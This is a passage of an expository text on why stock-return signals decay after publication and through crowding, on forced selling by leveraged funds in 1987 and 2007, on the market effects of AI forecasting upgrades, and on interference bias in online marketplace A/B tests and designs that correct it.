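Suppose a signal identifies a share that trades at $100 and will be worth $102 in a month. The first trader to buy a few shares earns about 2 per cent. If each $10 million of purchases raises the price by 50 cents, the return for later buyers falls to about 1.5 per cent after the first $10 million and to zero after $40 million. The same price impact narrowed the spread for batteries.

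If trading costs 50 cents a share, buyers stop at $30 million, when the price is $101.50. The signal still predicts a small rise, but nobody can profit from it. A researcher who ignored trading costs would conclude that the signal still worked.

### Returns before and after publication

Publication in an academic journal tells many traders about a signal at a known date, which makes this decline measurable. McLean and Pontiff (2016), in *Does Academic Research Destroy Stock Return Predictability?*, collected 97 signals from 80 studies. For each signal, they simulated buying the fifth of shares with the best values and selling short the fifth with the worst. A short seller borrows shares and sells them, hoping to buy them back more cheaply.

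| Period | Average length | Average monthly return | Estimated decline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original study's data | 323 months | 0.582% | – |
| Between the end of those data and publication | 56 months | 0.402% | 26% |
| After publication, up to 2013 | 156 months | 0.264% | 58% |

The estimated declines come from a regression that compares each signal's returns with its own earlier returns, so they differ slightly from declines calculated from the averages.

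Luck may also explain part of the decline, because researchers try many signals and publish the ones that did well. Returns due to luck disappear once the original data end, even if nobody has read the study. McLean and Pontiff therefore treat the 26 per cent fall before publication as the most that luck can explain, since some of it may come from traders who had seen drafts. They estimate that traders learning about the signal accounts for at least the remaining 32 points.

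Other changes after publication fit this explanation. Trading volume rose in the shares concerned, and short sellers concentrated more on those the signal marked as overpriced. Returns were lower for signals that cost less to trade on. Returns on a newly published signal also began to move more closely with those on other published signals, as they would if the same funds were trading on all of them.

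### How much of the decline comes from trading

In *Does Peer-Reviewed Research Help Predict Stock Returns?*, Chen, Lopez-Lira and Zimmermann (2022) compared published signals with signals that didn't come from journals. They calculated 29,000 ratios from company accounts and selected those that had predicted returns in the same periods as the published signals. After those periods, the ratios kept 51 per cent of their original returns and the published signals kept 53 per cent. If publication caused most of the decline, the ratios should have kept a larger share than the published signals.

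This is strong evidence against a special role for publication, but weaker evidence against a role for trading. Chen and colleagues found that the best mined ratios covered the same topics as published research, such as company investment and share issuance. Traders acting on a published signal may therefore have reduced the returns on similar unpublished ones.

In *Why and how systematic strategies decay*, Falck, Rej and Thesmar (2021) replicated 72 published signals and measured each one's Sharpe ratio, its average return divided by the volatility of that return. The ratio fell by about half after publication. The year of publication explained 30 per cent of the differences in this decline between signals, and signs of overfitting, such as a complicated formula, explained another 15 per cent. Measures of how easily funds could trade on a signal added almost no explanatory power. But the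 effect of publication year could reflect either overfitting or trading on the signal, since later researchers had tried more signals and later traders reacted faster.

Two other studies suggest that trading reduced the returns. *Publication Bias and the Cross-Section of Stock Returns* (Chen and Zimmermann, 2018) estimated that correcting for selective publication lowers the originally reported returns by only 12 per cent, too little to explain the later decline. Jacobs and Müller examined 241 signals in 39 national markets and found a reliable decline after publication only in the United States. They think barriers to trading protected the signals elsewhere. But researchers found most well-known signals in American data, so luck would also have inflated American returns the most.

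Cheaper trading may reduce a strategy's returns more than publication does. *What Drives Anomaly Decay?* (Brogaard, Nguyen and colleagues, 2023) found that returns fell mainly when shares became easier to trade, especially after American exchanges began quoting prices in cents instead of fractions of a dollar in 2001. According to LeCompte's *Why Stock Anomaly Returns Fade*, a later version of the study links such changes to 61 per cent of the decline in returns from 204 signals. *Have Capital Market Anomalies Attenuated in the Recent Era of High Liquidity* (2014) also found that returns roughly halved after the change to cents, and connected the fall to growth in hedge funds, short selling and trading volume.

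Trading probably explains a substantial part of the decline, but these studies don't agree on how much. The cause may hardly matter to an investor. Chen and Velikov estimate in *Zeroing In on the Expected Returns of Anomalies* that the average signal now earns 0.04 per cent a month after trading costs and the decline since publication.

### Forced sales by funds with the same shares

As returns shrink, funds may borrow more to keep their profits up. This raises their leverage, the ratio of a fund's assets to its equity, which is the money that belongs to its investors. Suppose a signal earns 4 per cent a year on the shares a fund owns. With leverage of three, the fund earns 12 per cent on its equity before interest. Once the signal earns only 1.5 per cent, the fund needs leverage of eight to earn the same return.

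Now take a fund with equity of 1, debts of 7 and assets of 8. A 2 per cent fall in prices reduces its assets to 7.84 and its equity to 0.84, so its leverage rises to 9.3. If its lenders or its own risk rules require it to return to 8, it can own only 8 × 0.84 = 6.72. It therefore has to sell 1.12, or about 14 per cent of its holdings. In general, a fund with leverage L that suffers a fall of r has to sell

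share of holdings = (L − 1)r / (1 − r)

With threefold leverage, the same fall would require it to sell only 4 per cent.

These sales lower prices for every fund with the same positions. Suppose prices drop another 1 per cent when all these funds sell 14 per cent of their holdings, and proportionally less when they sell less. The funds must then sell about 7 per cent of what remains, which lowers prices by a further 0.5 per cent, and so on. The total fall approaches 4 per cent, and each fund loses about 29 per cent of its equity instead of 16 per cent. If the first round of sales lowered prices by 2 per cent, each round would be as large as the last, and prices would keep falling until other buyers stepped in or the funds had nothing left to sell.

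An engineer who tested one fund at fixed prices could prove that a 2 per cent shock never costs it more than 20 per cent of its equity. To find out whether that limit holds in practice, the engineer would need to know how many of the same shares other leveraged funds own. Knowing which software those funds use isn't enough because, as *Penalize the Common Trade* (2026) points out, funds with quite different models can still make the same trades.

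### Portfolio insurance in October 1987

A fund can commit itself to selling in a falling market even if it has borrowed nothing. In the 1980s many American pension funds used portfolio insurance, a set of trading rules meant to keep the value of a portfolio above a floor. A fund could have bought the same protection as a put option, a contract that gives its owner the right to sell at a fixed price. Portfolio insurance imitated the option by moving money between shares and cash. The Black–Scholes option-pricing formula gave the number of shares to hold for each share insured:

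N(d), where d = [ln(S/K) + (r + σ²/2)T] / (σ√T)

Here S is the current price, K the floor, T the remaining time in years, r the interest rate and σ the volatility of the price. N(d) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below d. With a floor of $100, one year to go, volatility of 20 per cent and no interest, the rule works like this:

| Share price | Shares held per 1,000 insured | Shares to sell |
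|---|---|---|
| $100 | 540 | – |
| $90 | 335 | 205 |
| $85 | 238 | 97 |

The formula assumes that the fund's own trades don't affect S. It also assumes that the price never jumps, so the fund can always sell a little at each step on the way down. The first assumption was reasonable for a single pension fund, but a presidential task force later estimated that funds were managing $60 to $90 billion of shares this way. In the example, funds insuring $60 billion of shares would have to sell about $11 billion after a 10 per cent fall. If those sales pushed the price from $90 to $85, the funds would have to sell even more.

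Share prices fell sharply in the week before Monday, 19 October 1987, so many insured funds began that day with sales still to make. They sold heavily, mostly through share index futures. The Dow Jones index fell 22.6 per cent, its largest one-day percentage fall. Other traders couldn't easily tell whether the sellers were following a formula or had bad news about the economy, which gave them another reason not to buy. Many insured funds couldn't sell quickly enough, or at the prices the formula assumed, to get the protection they had planned.

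Economists still disagree about how much portfolio insurance contributed to the crash. Share prices also fell steeply that month in countries where few funds used it, so it can't be the whole explanation. Whatever started the fall, the hedging rule worked only if funds could sell without moving the market, and they couldn't when they all tried to sell at once.

### The quantitative funds in August 2007

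In the week of 6 August 2007, several hedge funds that chose shares by computer model suffered unprecedented losses. They were market-neutral, meaning they bought some shares and sold short a similar value of others, so a general fall in the market would have little effect on them. This gave them no protection against a similar fund closing its positions. Such a fund sells shares that the others own, which lowers the price, and buys back shares that the others have sold short, which raises the price, so the others lose on both.

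*What Happened to the Quants in August 2007?* (Khandani and Lo, 2007) proposed that the losses began with a forced sale of at least one large portfolio. Khandani and Lo simulated a typical strategy of this kind and compared the results with hedge fund returns. They suspected a forced sale because prices had moved so far and so fast. The seller may have been a fund or bank trading desk with several strategies, perhaps responding to a margin call, a lender's demand for more cash or collateral. The first losses then put pressure on other funds with similar portfolios.

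A follow-up, *What Happened To The Quants In August 2007?* (Khandani and Lo, 2011), used records of individual transactions to identify a short burst of selling on 1 August, from 10:45 to 11:30 a.m., and a longer one on 6 August, from the market's opening until 1 p.m. Both began with shares of financial companies. Khandani and Lo also simulated portfolios built on five common signals and found evidence that funds were already closing such positions in July and continued until the end of the year.

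Khandani and Lo also simulated a market maker, a firm that earns small profits by buying from people in a hurry to sell and selling to people in a hurry to buy. It made money before and after that week but lost heavily during it. They infer that real market makers began to withdraw their money on 8 August. With fewer buyers, each sale of a given size lowers the price more, so an estimate of price impact based on a calm month would have been too low.

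Khandani and Lo quote Goldman Sachs's chief financial officer as saying the firm was seeing "25-standard deviation moves, several days in a row". If daily returns followed a normal distribution, even one such day would be extremely unlikely in the lifetime of the universe. More likely, the firm had estimated the standard deviation from days when similar funds weren't all selling. Khandani and Lo's account of who sold first, and why, is a hypothesis, because they worked from simulations and market-wide data rather than the funds' own records.

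### What happens to prices when many investors upgrade their AI

The value of a better forecasting model can also shrink as competitors adopt it. *The opposing informational effects of AI trading* (Shimao, 2026) studies this in a market model where all investors can read the same public records, but a more capable AI extracts more from them. Each investor also has a private clue about the asset, such as a supplier's remark that orders are strong. Investors use their forecasts to decide how much to buy, and the price depends on these purchases and some random buying and selling.

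An investor whose AI has already inferred strong sales from public records learns less from the supplier's remark and so trades less on it. But a better forecast also reduces risk, which encourages larger trades. If β is the weight of the clue in the forecast, v the remaining uncertainty and γ the investor's aversion to risk, the number of extra shares bought for each unit of good private news is

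β / (γv)

In Shimao's main numerical example, an upgrade lowers β from 0.197 to 0.125 and v from 0.411 to 0.328. With γ at 0.9, the response falls from 0.53 to 0.42. The fall in β has the larger effect because the unpredictable part of the asset's payoff stops v from falling below a certain level, however good the AI becomes.

When investors trade less on what they have discovered, the price contains less of it. Shimao measures the precision of new information in the price as A²/σ², where A is the total response of demand to private clues and σ is the standard deviation of the random trading. In the example, 55 per cent of investors upgrade, and the effects come in three stages:

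- At first deployment, the upgraded AI has learned only from the old market. Precision falls from 2.47 to 2.26.
- With policies frozen, the market keeps running and the new prices enter everyone's records, but nobody retrains. Precision stays at 2.26, because investors still give their private clues the same weight.
- After retraining, every investor has fitted a new forecast to the new market. Precision falls to 2.07, 16 per cent below where it started.

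The last drop comes mainly from investors who never upgraded. Precision falls to 1.99 if only they retrain, but rises slightly to 2.27 if only the upgraded investors retrain. An investor can therefore keep the same software and still trade differently, because competitors have changed the prices the software learns from.

When upgraded investors trade, the price comes to reflect their analysis of public records, which helps some people who couldn't do that analysis themselves. In the table below, the limited observer knows only the current economic indicators, while the advanced one also processes three earlier periods of public records. Information is measured in nats, a standard unit, and the benefit of upgrading is in the model's units of money.

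| | Before the upgrade | Policies frozen | After retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Precision of new information | 2.47 | 2.26 | 2.07 |
| Information a limited observer gets from the price | 0.357 | 0.544 | 0.484 |
| Information an advanced observer gets from the price | 0.178 | 0.166 | 0.154 |
| Benefit of upgrading for one more investor | 0.0233 | 0.0061 | 0.0102 |

After retraining, the limited observer learns 36 per cent more from the price than before and the advanced one 13 per cent less. The benefit of upgrading falls by more than half, because an investor can now get some of the same analysis from the price without paying for it. Retraining reverses part of that fall, so measuring the benefit before competitors retrain would understate it.

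Shimao then built a market in which neural networks learn from prices that their own trades produce. When the same 55 per cent of investors switched from a small network to a large one, the benefit of upgrading fell 44 per cent, from 0.0213 to 0.0119. After the switch, seeing the price improved a limited observer's dividend forecasts by 12.4 per cent more than before, and an advanced observer's by 6.8 per cent less. Suppose a fund proves in a model of the old market that the larger network is worth buying at 0.015, and buys it. The proof is correct for that market, but the fund loses money once its competitors have upgraded too.

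Only part of this is a theorem. Shimao proves that at first deployment an upgrade can't raise the precision of new information, and must lower that precision if the upgrade improves the best possible forecast. The proof assumes that investors' private clues concern what drives the asset's payoff, and that each AI makes the best forecast its capacity allows. It doesn't establish what happens after retraining. Another theorem shows that the loss of new information and the gain to limited observers can occur together.

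The figures in the table are exact calculations for one invented economy. Shimao also tried 180 variations and found a usable equilibrium in 147. In all 147, limited observers learned more from the price, advanced observers learned less, and the benefit of upgrading fell. The simulated neural market showed changes in the same direction in all three training runs, although the networks had not settled when Shimao measured them. In a separate simulation of first deployment, larger networks lowered precision on average but raised it in two of six comparisons.

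The field data test the narrower idea that a price is more useful to someone who has done less analysis. Shimao forecast American companies' earnings in 58,807 cases from 2018 to 2025. Adding the current share price, the company's market value and its latest monthly return reduced a simple model's squared error by 0.60 per cent, but reduced a richer model's by only 0.14 per cent. In a test with 50 cases, when given the same hypothetical private estimate, GPT-6.1 Sol changed its forecast about 6 per cent less than the older GPT-5.2 did. Both results fit the theory, but neither shows what happened to market prices when funds adopted AI.

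### Evidence of crowding among AI-driven funds

Other recent work makes stronger claims about real markets. Meng and Chen (2026), in *AI-Driven Alpha Decay*, calculate that a typical signal now loses half its value in 18 months, compared with five to seven years before AI. Their formula for this half-life is

h = ln 2 / (θ + δ)

where θ is the rate at which a signal fades by itself and δ is the extra decay from AI trading. They set θ at 0.012 a month, which alone gives a half-life of 58 months. To reach 18 months, δ has to be about 0.027, so AI trading would cause more than two-thirds of the decay. That value depends on the model's assumptions, including that 70 per cent of institutions use AI and that their signals have a correlation of 0.6. Meng and Chen also report that institutions' portfolios became 42 per cent more similar between 2013 and 2024, but those portfolios are simulated, although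 the simulation is calibrated to real filings.

Studies of actual prices find that strategies have weakened. *Trading with the Devil* (2025) examined strategies that use a foundation model, a large general-purpose model, to forecast prices. Their Sharpe ratios declined steadily from early 2023 to early 2025. The paper suggests that the market was absorbing the model's signals, but the decline didn't change abruptly when either of two versions of the model came out. Over five years, several widely used signals lost nearly all their predictive power for an index of 500 Chinese companies, according to *AlphaAgent* (2025). The paper attributes much of this loss to crowding, but a change in the market or overfitting could produce the same decline.

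*Evaluating Structured Strategy Backtests* (2026) looked for crowding more directly and did not find it. It compared strategies' backtests with their live results and measured crowding by the number of similar strategies launched in the same year. That number did not explain the average decline from backtest to live performance. Timing explained more, because strategies did worst if their type had performed unusually well just before the launch. A provider that launches whatever has recently done well will tend to see returns fall even if nobody copies its strategies.

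*Return-Decay Residuals and Tail-Risk Forecasting* (2025) revises an earlier paper that interpreted departures from a smooth decay curve as crowding. It drops that interpretation because falling returns can have several causes. As *Penalize the Common Trade* argues, a convincing test would need records of what AI-driven funds own and when they trade, but none of these studies has such records.

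## Biased A/B tests on marketplaces and platforms

Online platforms can study their users far more closely than researchers can study AI-driven funds. They record every search and purchase, and they can test a new feature on some users before launching it for everyone.

In an A/B test, a platform gives a new feature to a randomly chosen treatment group and compares that group with a control group that keeps the old version. Random assignment makes the groups alike on average, so a later difference between them should come from the feature. To predict the effect of a full launch, the platform also has to assume that giving the feature to one user doesn't affect the others. Wang's *The Design of A/B Tests in an Online Marketplace* states this assumption for eBay's tests. Violations of it are called interference, and the French job-counselling trial is an example.

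### Sixty rooms and a hundred buyers

Suppose a booking site has 60 rooms for one night and 100 buyers who want one. With the old ranking of search results, 60 per cent of buyers try to book, and with a new ranking, 90 per cent do. If nobody gets the new ranking, 60 buyers try and the site sells 60 rooms. If everyone gets it, 90 buyers try but the site still sells 60 rooms, so the true gain in sales is zero.

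Now the site tests the new ranking on half the buyers. In the treatment group, 45 of 50 buyers try to book, compared with 30 of 50 in the control group. That makes 75 attempts for 60 rooms. If both groups have the same chance, 80 per cent of attempts succeed, so treated buyers get 36 rooms and control buyers get 24, an apparent gain of 50 per cent. Without the test, each group would have got 30 rooms, so the treated buyers' six extra rooms all came from the control group.

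| Rooms | Sold if nobody is treated | Sold if everyone is treated | True gain | Treated and control bookings in the test | Measured gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 60 | 60 | 0% | 36 and 24 | 50% |
| 75 | 60 | 75 | 25% | 45 and 30 | 50% |
| 90 or more | 60 | 90 | 50% | 45 and 30 | 50% |

The measured gain is the same in every row, so the site can't use it to work out which row it is in. With 75 rooms, every attempt succeeds during the test and the control group loses nothing. The shortage appears only after the launch, when 90 buyers compete for 75 rooms.

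Changing the share of buyers who get the new ranking doesn't remove the bias. If only one buyer in a hundred gets it, that buyer is still one and a half times as likely to get a room as anyone else. Running the test for longer narrows the margin of error but doesn't correct the estimate.

### Direct effects and effects through prices

In many markets the price rises before the goods run out. Munro, Wager and Xu (2023), in *Treatment Effects in Market Equilibrium*, study this case and split the effect of treating slightly more people into two parts:

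total effect = direct effect + effect through prices

The direct effect is the difference in average outcome between treated and untreated people who face the same market price. For the other part, let y be the average outcome, p the price and z the excess demand per person, which is demand minus supply. In a market with one good,

effect through prices = −(dy/dp) × Δz / (dz/dp)

where Δz is the amount by which the treatment raises excess demand at the current price. Dividing Δz by −dz/dp gives the price rise, as in the battery example, and multiplying that rise by dy/dp gives its effect on the outcome.

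Suppose room prices on the booking site adjust until supply meets demand, and each $1 rise makes one buyer in a hundred give up. At the old price, the new ranking would add 30 bookings per hundred buyers. If the number of rooms is fixed at 60, the price has to rise by $30, which removes all 30 extra bookings. If each $1 rise also adds half a room to the supply, the price rises by 30/1.5, or $20, so twenty buyers give up and ten extra bookings remain. In both cases an A/B test would measure a 30-percentage-point gap in booking rates, because both groups pay the same price.

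An ordinary A/B test therefore estimates only the direct effect. To estimate the effect that comes through prices, the platform needs to know how outcomes, supply and demand respond to price. Munro and colleagues propose measuring these responses by adding a tiny random surcharge or discount to each user's fees during the test. The surcharges and discounts cancel out on average, so the market price stays about where it was. Because they are so small, the test estimates the price effect less precisely than the direct effect.

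The method rests on several assumptions:

- The platform assigns the treatment at random, and everyone has some chance of being in either group.
- People affect one another only through market prices.
- Prices come close to balancing supply and demand, and only one set of prices would do so.
- Average supply, demand and outcomes change smoothly with price.
- The market has many participants.

The second assumption rules out the original booking example, where the price never moved and buyers took rooms directly from each other. The sum of the two effects is also only a first-order approximation to the effect of treating everyone, because the test measures slopes near current prices. It is exact in the example only because supply and demand there are linear.

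A platform can evaluate a new policy without knowing the slopes if the policy changes who gets the treatment but keeps total excess demand at its level in the test. Prices then stay the same too, so ordinary test data are enough. Munro and colleagues applied this to a cash-transfer experiment in Mexico. Choosing recipients by their characteristics, while keeping average land use constant, significantly raised estimated farm income. An engineer could use unchanged excess demand as a validity condition.

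### Measured bias at eBay, Airbnb and LinkedIn

In 2014 Thomas Blake and Dominic Coey analysed an email marketing experiment at eBay. A customer who gets an email may buy an item that another customer would otherwise have bought, which makes the email look more effective than it is. According to *Reducing Interference Bias in Online Marketplace Experiments Using Cluster Randomization* (Holtz, Lobel and colleagues, 2025), Blake and Coey's work and a later study found that ordinary marketplace tests can overstate effects by up to 100 per cent, or twice the true effect.

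Holtz and colleagues measured the bias at Airbnb by running two kinds of test at the same time for six days in March 2019. They sorted 2.6 million listings into nearly 8,000 clusters, grouping listings that guests tend to view in the same search session. In a quarter of the clusters, they assigned each listing separately to a higher or a lower guest fee. In the rest, all listings in a cluster got the same fee.

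When listings were assigned separately, the higher fee appeared to reduce bookings by 0.345 per listing. When whole clusters were assigned together, the reduction was 0.277. Interference therefore accounted for about 20 per cent of the first estimate, with a margin of error of 9 points. Guests who see both fees can switch to a cheaper place, but they have less chance to do so when all similar places charge the higher fee. Hosts copying each other probably explains little of the bias, since only a fifth of hosts had searched their own area in the month before.

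The largest figures for this bias come from online advertising. *Trustworthy Online Marketplace Experimentation with Budget-split Design* (Liu, Mao and Kang, 2020) describes an advertiser with a $100 budget who pays $20 each time an ad appears. If the advertiser already spends the whole budget, a better way of choosing viewers can't raise that spending. But in a test on half the viewers, the better method might win three of the five ads the budget covers, leaving two for the control group, and the platform would measure a 50 per cent gain in revenue.

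Liu and colleagues, who worked at LinkedIn, report that tests which ignore this typically overestimate effects by one to two times. The published version, *Trustworthy and Powerful Online Marketplace Experimentation with Budget-split Design* (2021), puts the bias at up to 230 per cent of the effect. With that bias, a feature that really raises revenue by 1 per cent would appear to raise it by 3.3 per cent.

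### Splitting the budgets

LinkedIn fixes this by dividing each advertiser's budget between the groups in proportion to their number of viewers, so that ads shown to one group can't use up the other's budget. The booking site could do the same by reserving 30 rooms for each group. The treatment group's 45 attempts would then fill its 30 rooms, the control group's 30 attempts would fill the other 30, and the measured gain would correctly be zero.

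Liu and colleagues prove that the method is unbiased under two assumptions: the groups don't affect each other in any other way, and a campaign with half the budget and half the audience behaves like the original. The second assumption is reasonable for a campaign with millions of potential viewers, but less so for one with a few hundred, where the bidding software has too little data to stabilize.

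The online retailer Zalando now uses the method for its advertising business. Restelli and Garcia Alvarado (2026), in *Scaling Reliable Experimentation in a Two-Sided AdTech Marketplace*, report that the company ran 8 experiments without split budgets in 2023 and more than 60 with split budgets by 2025. Running two tests at once requires four budgets for each campaign, one for every combination of versions. By the same logic, five tests would require 32, and each budget would be much smaller.

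Some interference remains even then. Zalando's software adjusts daily budgets and maximum bids according to a campaign's combined performance in both groups, so a change that helps one group can alter the other's bids. Staff sometimes make similar adjustments by hand. The models that predict clicks and purchases are also trained on the previous 7 or 28 days of data, so early in the test they still use data from before it began.

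A platform that itself matches buyers with sellers may be able to correct an ordinary test afterwards. Bright, Delarue and Lobel (2022) study platforms that do this matching by linear programming, a method for finding the best allocation within fixed limits. The calculation gives shadow prices, the value of one more unit of whatever is scarce. On the booking site, one more room would be worth one booking, but one more willing buyer would be worth nothing, so the treatment group's extra attempts would add no value.

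### Clusters and switchbacks

Holtz and colleagues used clusters to measure the bias, but a platform can also use them to reduce it. They reduce it more when more of a listing's competitors are in its own cluster. If the fee's direct effect on a listing is β and treating all its competitors adds γ, a full launch has an effect of β + γ. A test that assigns listings separately measures roughly β, because treated and control listings face the same mix of competitors. A test that assigns whole clusters measures β + cγ, where c is the share of each listing's competitors that are in its cluster.

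At Airbnb, β is about −0.345 and β + cγ about −0.277, so cγ is 0.068. If c were one half, γ would be 0.136 and a full launch would reduce bookings by 0.209 per listing. The ordinary test would then have overstated the loss by 65 per cent. Nobody knows c, so Holtz and colleagues call their 20 per cent estimate of the bias a lower bound.

They prove that, in a linear model like this one, clustering never makes the bias worse if the treatment affects all sellers in the same direction. The proof doesn't cover pricing software that raises demand for some sellers and lowers it for others. Clustering makes estimates much less precise, because listings in a cluster no longer provide independent evidence. Even with more than two million listings, Holtz and colleagues could only estimate that the bias was between about 11 and 29 per cent.

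A switchback test switches the whole market at random between the new version and the old one. Treated and control users are never in the market at the same time, but they may still compete for the same goods. Suppose 50 buyers arrive on Monday and 50 on Tuesday, all looking for one of 60 rooms on Saturday. If Monday's buyers get the new ranking, they take 45 rooms and leave 15 for Tuesday's buyers, so the ranking appears to triple bookings. If Tuesday's buyers get it instead, each day's buyers take 30 rooms and the ranking appears to have no effect. Averaged over both orders, treated buyers get 37.5 rooms and control buyers get 22.5, so the bias is larger than in the half-and-half test.

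Such carryover is likely on Airbnb, where guests often return to the site over days or weeks before they book. Switchbacks suit markets that clear quickly, such as taxi rides, but they have little statistical power. DoorDash, a food delivery company that chose split budgets instead, points out that the smallest effect a switchback can detect depends on the number of regions and time periods, not the number of customers. Liu and colleagues studied two marketplaces and looked at effects that a split-budget test would detect 80 per cent of the time. In both, switchbacks detected these effects about 5 per cent of the time, which is how often they would report an effect if there were none.

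### Randomising or isolating both sides

A platform can also randomise buyers and sellers separately and apply the feature only when both are in the treatment group. Liu, Shaikh and Toulis (2026), in *Randomization Inference in Two-Sided Market Experiments*, give the example of free shipping. The design produces four kinds of buyer–seller pair, and those in which only one side is treated reveal interference. If buyers with access to free shipping buy less from sellers who don't offer it than other buyers do, the offer has moved some purchases away from those sellers. The analysis assumes that interference affects a pair only through the share of the buyer's sellers who are treated and the share of the seller's buyers who are treated. The design doesn't work for features that can't vary by pair, such as a search algorithm that ranks all sellers for a buyer.

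Complete isolation goes further. On a video platform, for example, treated viewers see only posts by treated creators, and control viewers see only posts by control creators. This removes competition between the groups but leaves each viewer with fewer posts to choose from. *The Price of Isolation* (Shen, Li and colleagues, August 2026) reports the first large measurement of the resulting harm.

Shen and colleagues at Snap ran the same recommendation algorithm in every group, so any difference had to come from the isolation. One group contained 10 per cent of viewers and 70 per cent of creators, another 10 per cent of each, and a third 2 per cent of each. The isolation covered only posts that were new or had few views, which platforms need to test to find promising creators.

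| Change compared with the group that kept 70% of creators | 10% of creators | 2% of creators |
|---|---|---|
| Stories viewed | −1.2% | −7.6% |
| Viewing time | −12.3% | −29.8% |
| Stories watched to the end | −19.0% | −41.8% |

People opened almost as many stories in the 10 per cent group but finished far fewer, probably because the best available story suited them less well. Shen and colleagues model the loss from keeping a share p of creators as

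loss = 1 − p^(1/α)

where a smaller α means that outstanding matches are rarer and further ahead of the rest. For viewing time they estimate α at 14.9. To keep the loss below 5 per cent, each group then needs 0.95^14.9, or 47 per cent, of all creators and viewers, so the platform can run only one such test at a time. For stories watched to the end, each group would need 62 per cent, which is impossible with two groups.

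The formula doesn't include platform size, so the loss wouldn't shrink as the platform grew. This holds only if outstanding matches follow the heavy-tailed distribution that Shen and colleagues assume, which their data can't confirm. The formula also underestimated the loss of viewing time in the smallest group, predicting 21 per cent when the actual loss was 30 per cent. The effect on total viewing was about a tenth of the effect on new posts, partly because viewers watched established posts instead.

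In a real test, both groups would suffer a similar loss, so most of it would cancel out when the platform compared them. But the platform would still measure the feature's effect on viewers who have a poorer choice of posts than they would have after a launch.

### Price tests and fairness

Many of these designs charge different people different prices for the same thing, which customers dislike. *Two-Sided Prioritized Ranking* (Habibi, Khanalizadeh and Ziaeian, 2026) describes the case of Instacart, an American grocery delivery company. Reporters found that shoppers were paying different prices for identical items at the same store, differences that could add up to $1,200 a year. In a September 2025 survey by Consumer Reports, 72 per cent of Instacart users opposed the practice whatever the reason for it. In December Instacart announced that it would end these tests, saying they fell short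 of customers' expectations. Amazon had apologised and paid refunds after a similar test on DVDs in 2000.

European competition law also tightly regulates such price differences. Telling customers about the experiment could change how they shop and spoil the result, though it might seem fairer. The random surcharges and discounts that Munro and colleagues propose would face the same objections, even if each were only a few cents.

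Assigning prices to items rather than to customers avoids the problem, because everyone pays the same for a given item. But customers then switch between items, as they did at Airbnb. Habibi and colleagues propose changing the order of search results instead. A small share of items gets the new price, an equal share serves as the control, and the rest stay as they are. Half the customers see the items with the new price first and the control items last, and the other half see the reverse. Everyone can still find every item at the same price, but people mostly look at the top of a list, so the two groups respond to different prices.

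In simulations built on Expedia hotel searches, this design had less bias than assigning prices to items at random, and its estimates varied much less than those from clusters. No platform has reported using it on real customers. It also puts less relevant items at the top, and if few items take part, customers may miss some good matches, as Snap's viewers did. The design assumes that nothing runs out, so it wouldn't correct the bias in the booking example.

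### Tests that favour the worse option

A biased test can still show which version is better, and sometimes that is all a platform needs to know. Liu and colleagues had not yet seen interference reverse the direction of a result, though they thought it possible. Price tests are a likely place for such a reversal.

Suppose every host on a site charges $100, and raising every price to $110 would reduce bookings by 5 per cent but increase revenue by 4.5 per cent. In a test, half the listings charge $110 and lose 20 per cent of their bookings, mostly to the other half, which gain 15 per cent. For every $100 that a listing earned before, the treated listings now earn $88 and the control listings $115, so the price rise appears to reduce revenue sharply. The site may conclude that its customers are very sensitive to price and cut prices everywhere, which would lower its revenue. *Price Experimentation*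 (Dhaouadi, Johari and colleagues, 2023) derives the conditions under which a test reverses the sign of the effect on revenue in this way. It also shows that if the test treats exactly half the units, the symmetry between the groups makes it possible to remove the bias completely.

Learning algorithms can also interfere with each other through shared data. *Choosing the Better Bandit Algorithm under Data Sharing* (Li, Wang and Wang, 2025) describes a field experiment in which a platform recommended more recent posts to the treatment group. People in the control group began to see more recent posts too, because both groups' algorithms learned from the same clicks.

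A platform might test two algorithms that recommend songs. One always plays the song with the best average rating so far, while the other occasionally tries something else. On its own, the first may play a mediocre song forever because a better one got a bad rating early on. If the two share data during the test, the first learns about the better song from the second's trials, without having to play bad songs to find it. It can therefore win the test, but if the platform then launches it for everyone, those trials stop. Li and colleagues prove that the worse algorithm wins in this way when it explores too little. If it is worse because it explores too much, the better algorithm still wins.

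They suggest a check that fits the way companies already launch features, which is to increase the share of users in stages. If average performance across all users falls as the apparent winner gets a larger share, the test has probably favoured the wrong algorithm. The booking site could use the same check, since it would sell 60 rooms at every stage and see no gain. But demand also changes from week to week, so a small fall or a missing gain would be hard to recognise.

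### Using test results in a world model

The bias is negligible when the groups barely compete. In the booking example, that requires at least 90 rooms. *Experimental Design in Two-Sided Platforms*, by Johari, Li and Weintraub, shows that a test on customers is unbiased when demand is very scarce compared with supply, and a test on listings is unbiased when supply is very scarce. If every listing sells out, a treated listing can't take bookings from the others. The Airbnb results fit this pattern. In the listing-level test, interference made up 29 per cent of the estimate where demand was scarce and 12 per cent where supply was scarce, though the difference isn't statistically significant. The price effect in Munro and colleagues' formula is also zero if the treatment leaves excess demand unchanged or if the outcome doesn't depend on the price.

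An engineer who can't show that one of these conditions holds shouldn't calibrate a world model with an unadjusted test result. If the engineer enters "the new ranking raises bookings by 50 per cent", a model without a limit on rooms predicts 90 bookings a night. A verifier would then confirm the specification "the site sells at least 75 rooms", although there are only 60. Scaling every test result down by the same percentage wouldn't reliably correct the bias, which ranges from a fifth of the estimate at Airbnb to all of it in the booking example.

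It would be better to take booking attempts from the test, since the room shortage doesn't affect them here, and to represent the 60 rooms separately. Similarly, a world model that calculates market prices needs the direct effect, because entering the total effect would count the price response twice. A model with fixed prices needs the total effect, measured with the feature given to the same share of users as will actually have it.

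Even a test without interference between the groups measures only the reactions that occur while it runs. The Airbnb experiment lasted six days, so hosts who would eventually respond to a higher fee by lowering their prices or leaving the site had little time to do either. Uber drivers, by comparison, took about eight weeks to adjust to a new fare.

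## Models that include participants' best responses

To compare policies without running them, an engineer can model what participants want and calculate how they would respond to each policy. The economist Heinrich von Stackelberg did this in 1934 for two companies of unequal power. In his model, the larger company (the leader) decides how much to produce, knowing how the smaller one (the follower) will react. Researchers now use the same structure, called a bilevel model or Stackelberg game, for tolls, taxes, electricity bids and security patrols.

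### The leader's problem and the follower's problem

The leader chooses x, such as a toll, from a set of permitted options X. The follower sees x and chooses y from the options K(x) that remain open. In full, the problem is

choose x in X to maximise F(x, y), where y maximises f(x, y) over K(x)

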